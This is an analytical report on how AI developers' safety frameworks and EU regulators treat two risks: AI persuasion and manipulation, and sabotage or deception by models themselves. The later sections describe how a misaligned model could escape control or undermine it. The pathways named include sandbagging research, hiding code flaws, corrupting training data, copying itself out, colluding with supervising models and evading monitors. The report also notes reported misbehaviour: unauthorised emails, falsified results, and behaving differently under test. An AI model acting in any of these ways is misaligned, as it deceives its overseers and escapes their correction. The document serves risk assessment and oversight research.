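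In November, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. She told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

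Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the exemption ends once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. Article 55 partly supports this reading because it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But the reading is broad, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

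Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

None of the questions made public so far specifically concerns harmful manipulation. This is understandable, because a company can usually find evidence of a break-in when an AI agent attacks its servers, while people misled by a model may never realise it. The Commission will therefore depend heavily on providers' own assessments of manipulation, at least until it can run its own tests. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups make a similar complaint about the Act's most demanding duties in general and call for the EU to develop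 the capacity to check companies' claims.

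## Is persuasion dangerous enough to have a threshold?

AI companies agree that biological weapons need a threshold, but they disagree about persuasion. OpenAI gave persuasion a full set of thresholds in 2023 and removed them in April 2025. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later but calls it exploratory. Anthropic has no persuasion threshold, and Meta's covers only mass fraud.

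The experimental evidence that AI can persuade people has become much stronger. By 2026, AI models could change people's minds in text conversations more effectively than champion debaters. It is less clear whether this ability leads to harm on the scale that companies set thresholds for.

### OpenAI's four levels

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded a model by the kind of human persuasion it could replace at almost no cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of work, such as holding a long one-to-one conversation or producing a polished podcast. If a model can do that work, anyone with access to it can produce as much strong persuasion as they like.

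| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Scammers, biased journalists and campaigns would gain a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
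| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Someone could use the model to control states, extract secrets or interfere with democracy |

OpenAI could release only models graded Medium or below, so a high grade for persuasion alone could have stopped a release. The persuasion category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.

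The top two levels would have been very hard to test. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent", and a party leader or famous campaigner gets influence from office, reputation and years of work as well as from words, so an experimenter can't easily compare a chatbot with one. The Critical level is also vague about what people must be persuaded to do, and persuading almost anyone to give away a pound is much easier than persuading them to give away their savings.

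### Why OpenAI removed the category

In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It most likely failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because a slow campaign to change opinions would often be neither. Persuasion may also fail the severity test, because it is hard to show that a model's words alone would kill thousands of people.

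OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need societal solutions. It pointed to its work on technical standards for recording the origin of digital content, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. It said it would deal with the rest by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

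OpenAI's research list retains parts of the old category. It covers deception of a model's overseers and social engineering when a longer attack requires it, but no longer the persuasion of ordinary people.

Persuasion returned in a weaker form in May 2026, when OpenAI published its governance framework, which counts influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as harmful manipulation. The framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It mentions a "risk tier" for manipulation but doesn't describe one, although a fuller, unpublished version may. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

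There is a good case for that preference. The harm from persuasion depends heavily on who uses a model, on what subject, and how many people they reach, and a test before release can't show any of this. The same skill can produce an appeal for famine relief or a smear against a minority. A company that monitors its own service may notice hundreds of accounts promoting the same false story, and because opinions usually change slowly, it may have time to intervene.

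But monitoring and usage rules don't remove the need for a threshold. OpenAI also forbids people to use its models to make biological weapons, yet it still tests whether the models could help and requires stronger safeguards when they might. A threshold marks the point where the ordinary rules are no longer enough. A company also can't monitor text once a user copies it into another service, or anything someone does with downloaded weights on their own computer.

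These objections are reason enough for OpenAI to keep measuring persuasion before release, but not to withhold a model because of the result. Withholding a model would require evidence that persuasive models cause severe harm.

### Google's exploratory threshold

Google treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse and has one Critical Capability Level for it. A model reaches that level only if it meets all of several conditions.

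The model must have "manipulative capabilities", a term Google's framework doesn't explain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers relevant evidence and leaves the person free to examine it. If Google applies the same distinction, a model that convinced everyone by sound argument would not reach the level.

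To reach Google's threshold, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". Occasional successes or small shifts in opinion wouldn't count. The word "and" suggests that people must act differently, not just think differently. Google doesn't quantify any of this.

The change must happen in "identified high stakes contexts", so Google has to decide in advance which contexts count. The framework doesn't list them, but Akbulut and colleagues ran their tests on public policy, personal finance and health.

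The persuasion must also happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so the person being persuaded has to talk to the model. This seems to leave out a political group that uses a model to write false stories and posts them on social media, because the readers never interact with the model.

Finally, the result must be additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This is the hardest part to establish, because it requires estimating how much damage the changes in belief and behaviour would do.

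Google recommends moderately strict protection for the weights of a model that reaches this level, enough to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It decided against stricter protection because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI may have removed its persuasion category for similar reasons, but Google kept the danger in its framework and chose lighter protection.

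Google's lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels, added in April 2026, doesn't include manipulation. A model that helped swindlers take a few million pounds from pensioners might therefore fall below Google's only manipulation threshold, and Google would have to address the harm under its other safety policies.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has a framework with a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" for risks it considers intolerable. In July 2025, it reported that most of the models it had tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, because they influenced people effectively, and that none had crossed the red line. A warning that applies to most models does little to show which of them need more attention.

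### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its four experiments involved 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with a human or a leading AI model arguing for a particular position, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured how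 much further these conversations moved opinions than the control conversations did.

They made a serious effort to find good human persuaders. They held a tournament with 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

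| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models were more persuasive than every human group, and no individual human did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

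After eight hours of coaching, the debaters' persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. They used a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed, which let it say much more in each turn. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply and sent them within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached champions disappeared.

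The design may have exaggerated this advantage somewhat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The results also apply only to text conversations between strangers. A doctor, a friend or a skilled salesperson speaking face to face might do much better than the human persuaders in these experiments.

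Even so, the study is strong evidence that models have passed the Medium level in OpenAI's old framework, which used a conversation with a randomly chosen person as one comparison. It doesn't show that they have reached High, because nobody knows how a champion debater in a chat window compares with a country-wide change agent.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

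One conversation with an AI therefore still has an effect after most of a year, but a small one. Whether it matters that the effect is so small by then depends on the harm. A scammer needs the victim to stay convinced only until the money is gone, and a campaign could talk to voters in the last week before an election. A movement that wanted to change a country's politics permanently would need people to keep talking to the model. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or increase it.

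### Do people respond to facts or to falsehoods?

AI persuasion would be less worrying if it worked mainly by giving people good evidence, and two large studies from 2025 suggest that information does matter a great deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers randomly assigned different instructions to AI models and counted the claims the models made, so they could check whether the instructions that produced more claims also changed more minds. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, providing many facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual or using a bigger model. In the other study, AI agents also persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

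The newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when it had to write at human speed. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

However, the claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well, accounting for 75 per cent of the variation. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

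These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign some models to tell the truth and others to invent things. But they suggest that a model told to ignore the truth might be almost as persuasive. That would be worrying even if the model were usually honest, because the same ability would make it good at both teaching and lying.

A persuasion score can't show whether a model is manipulative, because a model that changes someone's mind with sound evidence gets the same score as one that does it with invented statistics. Earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. A threshold for harmful manipulation therefore has to measure both how persuasive a model is and how it persuades people.

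### Google's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group talked to a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The second talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The third, a comparison group, did not use AI and read cards with one-sided arguments.

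In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a safe fund and a risky one. They then received arguments for one of the funds, from either the model or the cards, and could change their minds. Finally, they chose whether to stake a small bonus on their decision. In the public policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate to a campaign group. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

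The results below are for the model with manipulative instructions. Each figure is an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in the AI group divided by the odds in the group that read cards, so 1 means no difference. In finance, about 65 per cent of people who began on the other side switched after talking to the AI, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

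| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became much surer of an existing view | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 (unclear) |
| Switched sides | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 | 1.20 (unclear) | 1.07 (unclear) |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 (unclear) | 1.52 | 1.16 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the result is compatible with no effect. The AI was very effective in finance, moderately effective in public policy and not much better than the cards in health. Participants found the health conversations repetitive and unhelpful, possibly because the model's safety training made it more cautious there. The cards were also unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers.

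Most surprisingly, manipulation added little to the model's influence. In the public policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 9 per cent when it was not. Yet across the three subjects, the manipulative version had a significantly larger effect on only three of the twelve outcomes. Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people were less likely to change their views or behaviour in conversations where the model used them. People were more likely to change their views where the model blamed some other group.

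A threshold based on how often a model uses manipulative tactics might lead a company to worry about a clumsy model whose threats persuade nobody and overlook a subtle one. Counting the tactics is also difficult. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI model to do it, and its judgements were about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set made up largely of borderline cases.

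A more basic weakness of the design is that no participant talked to an AI without a hidden goal. A live conversation may hold people's attention better than a set of cards, especially on a technical subject such as investment. The experiments show that in some settings a one-sided chatbot persuades people more than one-sided reading does, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from manipulation. An honest chatbot that openly argued for the same fund would have been a better comparison.

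### From a changed mind to a harmful act

A changed opinion may not lead to changed behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, manipulative conversations nearly doubled the share of people who switched to the other fund, but the share who staked their bonus rose only from 52 to 62 per cent. In public policy, about 40 per cent signed a petition after such a conversation, compared with 34 per cent after reading the cards. Donations rose from 12 to 15 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

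Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. Conversations full of information, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A company that tested only its model's effect on opinions could therefore misjudge how well the model gets people to act.

AI models can be very good at persuasion. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The AI explained what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier research on political action. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and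 the canvassers by about 7. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so much of the difference came from larger gifts. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

This is a real change in behaviour, but it isn't harm. The money went to a good cause, and nobody lost more than a pound. People probably think harder before they hand over their savings or stop taking a medicine. In Google's studies, the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictional, and the researchers told participants so afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical.

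Biologists have the same problem and solve it by asking novices to make a harmless virus. This works fairly well because making a dangerous virus involves much of the same laboratory work. There is no similar reason to think that persuading someone to donate a pound takes the same skill as persuading them to ruin themselves. Ordinary fraud, in which victims do lose their savings, may be a better comparison, but the experiments did not include it.

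Persuasion may also work less well outside experiments. The participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, whereas a voter can close the window after ten seconds. A campaign also needs accounts on the platforms where people talk, and those platforms try to block fake ones. Hackenburg and colleagues add that in online media, the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness.

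Telling people that an argument comes from an AI, so that they can discount it, looks like a weak defence. According to research the same authors cite, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. If so, the content-origin standards that OpenAI supports may help people identify AI-written propaganda without protecting them from its effects.

### What a persuasion threshold would need

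To turn these results into a threshold, a company would need a baseline, a high-stakes setting, an estimate of how many people the model would reach, and an estimate of the resulting damage. Only the baseline is reasonably complete.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people, professionals and champions, and Akbulut and colleagues compared it with that of written arguments. The choice of baseline matters because a model can look impressive against one and unremarkable against another. For a misuse threshold, the best baseline is probably whatever a malicious person could otherwise afford. A state that already employs hundreds of propagandists gains less from a persuasive model than a small gang does. Cost should also count, because a model that was slightly worse than a canvasser but cost a thousandth as much could do far more damage, a point made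 in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

Researchers have tested persuasion in high-stakes settings only through simulations. Google has tested three such settings, and the results varied greatly between them. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A company therefore can't assume that test results on investments in America apply to vaccines in India. It would have to test each of the settings that worry it most, ideally with the people most at risk.

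Nobody has a good estimate of how many people a persuasive model would reach. A company knows how many people use its chatbot (hundreds of millions a week for the largest services), but not how many of them would talk to a version that someone had set up to mislead them, or how many would stay for 14 minutes.

The estimate of damage is missing too. In principle, the calculation is simple:

expected damage = people reached × extra share who act × damage per act

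Suppose a criminal group uses a model to hold 2 million conversations, each with a different person. Because of the model, an extra 0.5 per cent of those people, or 10,000 victims, send money and lose $3,000 each. The extra damage is $30 million. To reach $1 billion, the lower of OpenAI's two financial bars, the group would need about 67 million conversations at the same rate, or fewer if the model were far more persuasive or the victims richer. In this invented example, doubling the audience adds as much damage as doubling the model's extra effect, so a persuasion score alone can't determine whether a model is dangerous.

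Companies could do this calculation for fraud. Banks and police record how many people fall for scams and how much they lose, and researchers could test whether a model makes people more likely to take the first harmless step in a simulated scam. This makes fraud the most promising subject for a firm persuasion threshold, and Meta already has one.

The harm from political manipulation is much harder to calculate. It requires a value for each vote that someone casts because of a lie, and people disagree about whether such a value makes sense. Even counting those votes is difficult, since an effect of 1.9 points on an opinion scale after ten months doesn't translate into a number of votes. A company could instead base its threshold on the size of the effect and the audience, without assigning a value to the result. That would be closer to the European code's approach.

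The calculation also works badly for tiny audiences. A model that persuaded one finance minister, or one engineer who checks its safety, might do more harm than one that misled a million voters. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a model with the wrong goals could influence its auditors. But their participants were members of the public discussing policies that most of them had no power over. An official with expert advisers and time to think might be much harder to persuade.

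The present evidence better supports a threshold that triggers further investigation than one that blocks a release. For example, a company could commit to studying a model's likely uses and audience, and to strengthening its monitoring, once the model outperforms trained professionals at changing behaviour in a high-stakes setting. It could then restrict the model if the study found a credible route to severe harm. Models have already outperformed professionals at raising small donations by text, so a company with such a rule should now test whether they also do so at changing how people save, vote or look after their health.

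## How do the rules classify sabotage and deception by the model itself?

When a model sabotages its user's work without being asked, there is no attacker whose uplift testers could measure, as there is when a swindler uses a model to deceive pensioners. Sabotage also relies mostly on the same ordinary skills that make the model useful.

The first damage from sabotage may be hard to see. Suppose a developer asks a model to check whether a filter blocks questions about pathogens, and the model leaves the failures out of its summary. The company then releases its next model behind the faulty filter, and a year later someone gets past it. The sabotage would not have met a severity bar based on deaths when it happened, because nobody had been hurt yet, and investigators might later blame the attacker or the filter.

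Sabotage also does not easily meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The danger is that engineers won't find a hidden flaw, but the flaw may do nothing for years, and they can remove it if they find it in time.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI classify sabotage and deception by a model in different ways. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on what people trust the model to do. Google has combined the problem with its thresholds for AI research, and OpenAI's main framework treats it as a complication of other dangers.

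### Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings

Anthropic calls the entries in its policy "capability or usage" thresholds, and its threshold for sabotage is the reason it needs the second word. Anthropic applies it to "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The definition has five main elements:

- The system is "highly relied on", so people act on its work without redoing it. A model whose summary of a safety test goes straight to executives is more relied on than one whose every line of code an engineer checks.
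- It has "extensive access to sensitive assets". Anthropic doesn't list these, but they would presumably include training data, security systems and the weights of other models.
- It has "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The bar for ability is fairly low, perhaps because an insider with the passwords needs less cunning than a burglar.
- It could plausibly carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". The assessors therefore assume a bad goal instead of asking whether the model has one. Someone might have trained the goal into it, or it might have arisen by accident.
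- The sabotage would lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The harm is a rise in probability, so nobody has to have died yet.

Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, since a developer can usually undo what it discovers.

Under this definition, the same model can be above the threshold inside an AI company and below it on a shop's customer-service page. A developer can also bring a model back below the threshold by removing its access, without changing the model. The definition suits sabotage better than a pure test of ability, which would catch every competent model. But Anthropic gives no figures for "highly" or "extensive", and a company's reliance on a model can grow gradually. No test before release can show how much staff will trust the model six months later, so the company has to keep checking.

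Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside large AI companies, where models can influence both the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Later it may apply to models that governments use.

Anthropic commits itself only to reporting on this risk, but it recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first, developers can argue that their models aren't capable of it. As models improve, developers will probably also have to limit what the models can access, monitor them, and provide evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

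The standard rises once models can automate AI research. By then, models may have produced much of the analysis in a developer's safety argument, and Anthropic recommends that the developer consider whether those models tampered with it.

### Google's move from reasoning levels to a joint domain

Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, made misalignment a separate domain with two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out the means to an end. A model reached Level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of where and how the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

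A model reached Level 2 when Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning. Google suggested automated monitoring for Level 1 but only further research for Level 2. It described the whole section as "illustrative only" and did not say how much of this risk it would accept.

Version 3.1, published seven months later, merged misalignment with AI research. Google kept the wording of Level 1 almost unchanged but made it a Tracked Capability Level, which belongs to the lower tier and carries duties. Google removed Level 2. Misalignment that could cause severe harm now comes under two critical levels for research ability. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

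The merger makes sense because a model that does much of a company's research has the most opportunities to corrupt it, and the company has a strong incentive to give such a model more work and access. Google calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" because it can make both misuse and misalignment worse.

But a model's research ability is only a rough proxy for how much people rely on it. A finance ministry might trust a model with its most important decisions even if the model couldn't do AI research. If that model were also stealthy, Google would place it only in the lower tier and wouldn't require a safety case. That tier's label of "significant but not severe" harm seems mild for a model that might escape human control.

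Before widely releasing a model that reaches the lower tier, or using it internally for high-risk work such as building security infrastructure, Google must still judge that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Alternatively, it can judge that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Google has no such exception for misuse, where a malicious user supplies the intention. The exception is reasonable in principle, since otherwise Google would have to treat every model capable of stealth as untrustworthy. But it lets Google clear a model because it appears to behave well, and good behaviour is harder to establish than a lack of ability.

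Google's level also depends on what its assessors "cannot rule out". OpenAI and Anthropic use similar reasoning when they apply weapons safeguards as a precaution, but Google includes it in the definition of the level. A better test could therefore place an unchanged model below the level.

### OpenAI's Research Categories and loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI defines two of its Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity", whereas it defines its Tracked Categories by ability alone. Its examples of a model undermining safeguards include deceiving people, colluding with another model that is supposed to supervise it, and planting weaknesses in safety code.

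If a model sandbags, OpenAI's listed response is to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautiously high level of capability. OpenAI describes both this response and its requirement that safeguards withstand a model able to undermine them as "potential", so neither is a firm commitment.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the cyber category clearly triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as having a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. At that level, OpenAI requires stronger security controls but not safeguards against misalignment. This is a serious gap, because a model with that job would be very well placed to sabotage OpenAI's research. The gap matters less for Astra, which reached the cyber thresholds anyway,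 than it would for a model better at research than at hacking.

According to the same critique, OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could apply to any danger at any level.

OpenAI's governance framework, from May 2026, is more specific about what a dangerous model would look like. In defining loss of control, OpenAI combines the European Code's wording with California's list of crimes that a model might commit unsupervised. It then sets out three tiers:

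| Tier | Skill at ordinary work | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable at complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert on long and complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection by various tests and by monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the best experts at most complex projects, and able to work alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

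One of OpenAI's examples for the second tier is a model that can insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. The model in the railway signals case did exactly this, so OpenAI has a written level that fits sabotage, even though its main framework lacks one.

However, each tier combines two abilities that may develop separately. A model might write software as well as an expert but deceive people badly, or the reverse, and OpenAI doesn't explain which tier such a model would belong to. The tiers also leave out what the model has access to. OpenAI considers the tiers when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't assign particular safeguards to each one. It calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

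### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has gone further than the other two companies by publishing a full argument about the risk of sabotage by a particular model. It began with a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, in which it put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic's policy at the time required an argument about misalignment only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but said this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

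Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report excludes harm in which people's malicious acts are central but includes innocent mistakes in especially sensitive places, so Anthropic uses "sabotage" more broadly than the usual sense of deliberate corruption.

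Anthropic considered eight pathways that are not catastrophes in themselves but could make one more likely. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It then rated the protection provided by the model's apparent lack of bad intentions and by safeguards such as monitoring.

| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Protection from lack of propensity | Protection from monitoring |
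|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, across many tasks | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Fairly frequent, fairly difficult | Strong | Moderate |
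| Copying itself to an outside computer and operating there | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running persistently inside the company without authorisation | Fairly frequent, difficult | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Frequent, fairly difficult | Strong | Weak |

A plan that requires frequent misbehaviour would need a persistent bad goal, which Anthropic thinks its tests would have detected. A plan with very difficult steps would need more skill than Opus 4.6 has. The most worrying pathway would therefore need only one easy act, and none of the seven pathways with definite ratings is like that. This is reassuring if Anthropic has rated them correctly and has not missed a pathway.

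In the first pathway, the model would write buggy code, pursue unpromising ideas or draw false conclusions whenever it could pass these off as ordinary errors. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to run a given experiment or build a given safeguard, because people were still frequently involved in all the critical work. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as it automates more of its research.

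Where monitoring is weak, Anthropic's argument relies more on the model's apparent lack of harmful tendencies, which is the main reason for confidence in the first and last pathways. Unauthorised internal operation of a model looks like the least protected pathway, since neither kind of protection is better than moderate.

Anthropic supports its case with four claims. The first is that a model trained by its current methods is unlikely to have a dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across many situations. Earlier models had been widely used without showing signs of such a goal, and researchers who tried to create subtly misaligned models found it difficult. Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, to score the training tasks for whether they rewarded the pursuit of power. Every task it managed to score got 18 or less out of 100. This is an easy way to check many tasks,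 but it is weak evidence if the older model is itself untrustworthy.

The second claim is that Anthropic looked for such a goal in Opus 4.6 and didn't find one. The company used simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, outside testing, and records of the model's behavior in early use. It did find lesser faults. In rare cases, the model sent emails without permission, and it sometimes falsified results when a tool failed. Anthropic attributes most of these to the model being too eager to finish the task.

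Anthropic's third claim is that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden a dangerous goal from these tests. The model made careless mistakes, such as miscalculating dates and accidentally deleting files, and a model that does this would probably struggle to hide a goal perfectly. Anthropic had also tried its methods on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly underperformed at research, which an auditor could mistake for ordinary incompetence. That is the behaviour in the first pathway, so the exercise generally supports Anthropic's claim but casts some doubt on it where monitoring is already weak.

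The last claim is that the model was not good enough at long-term planning, or at complex reasoning without writing it down, to carry out ambitious sabotage under Anthropic's safeguards. Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at acting covertly when told to, but it still failed much more often than it succeeded.

Anthropic doesn't think any one of the first three claims is enough to rule out a dangerous goal. It is also less sure that the model is free of bad goals that appear only in unusual situations. It assumed that a few of these might exist undiscovered, and relied on its security and monitoring to contain them. Detecting a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from important work. But the automatic monitors didn't cover every internal use, and Anthropic hadn't tested them from end to end.

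It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic believes this applies both to the risk its own model adds and to the risk from the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices.

Part of this argument will get weaker over time. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 safe partly because it resembled Opus 4.5, which had caused no alarm. It acknowledges that nobody can use this reasoning to clear all future models. Small steps can add up to a large change, as they can with uplift. OpenAI measures uplift against a fixed 2021 baseline, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model's motives.

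### What the outside reviewers concluded

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect misalignment. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved differently when it recognised a test. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more of the same kind.

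METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It wrote this in March 2026, before the companies disclosed that summer's break-ins. A few weeks without a major incident are good evidence against crude misbehaviour, which users would notice, but poor evidence against corrupted research or hidden weaknesses, whose damage may take much longer to appear. Anthropic itself discusses the possibility that a misaligned model might do nothing noticeable for many months after release, though it thinks this very unlikely without earlier failures as a warning. Experience after release also comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model.

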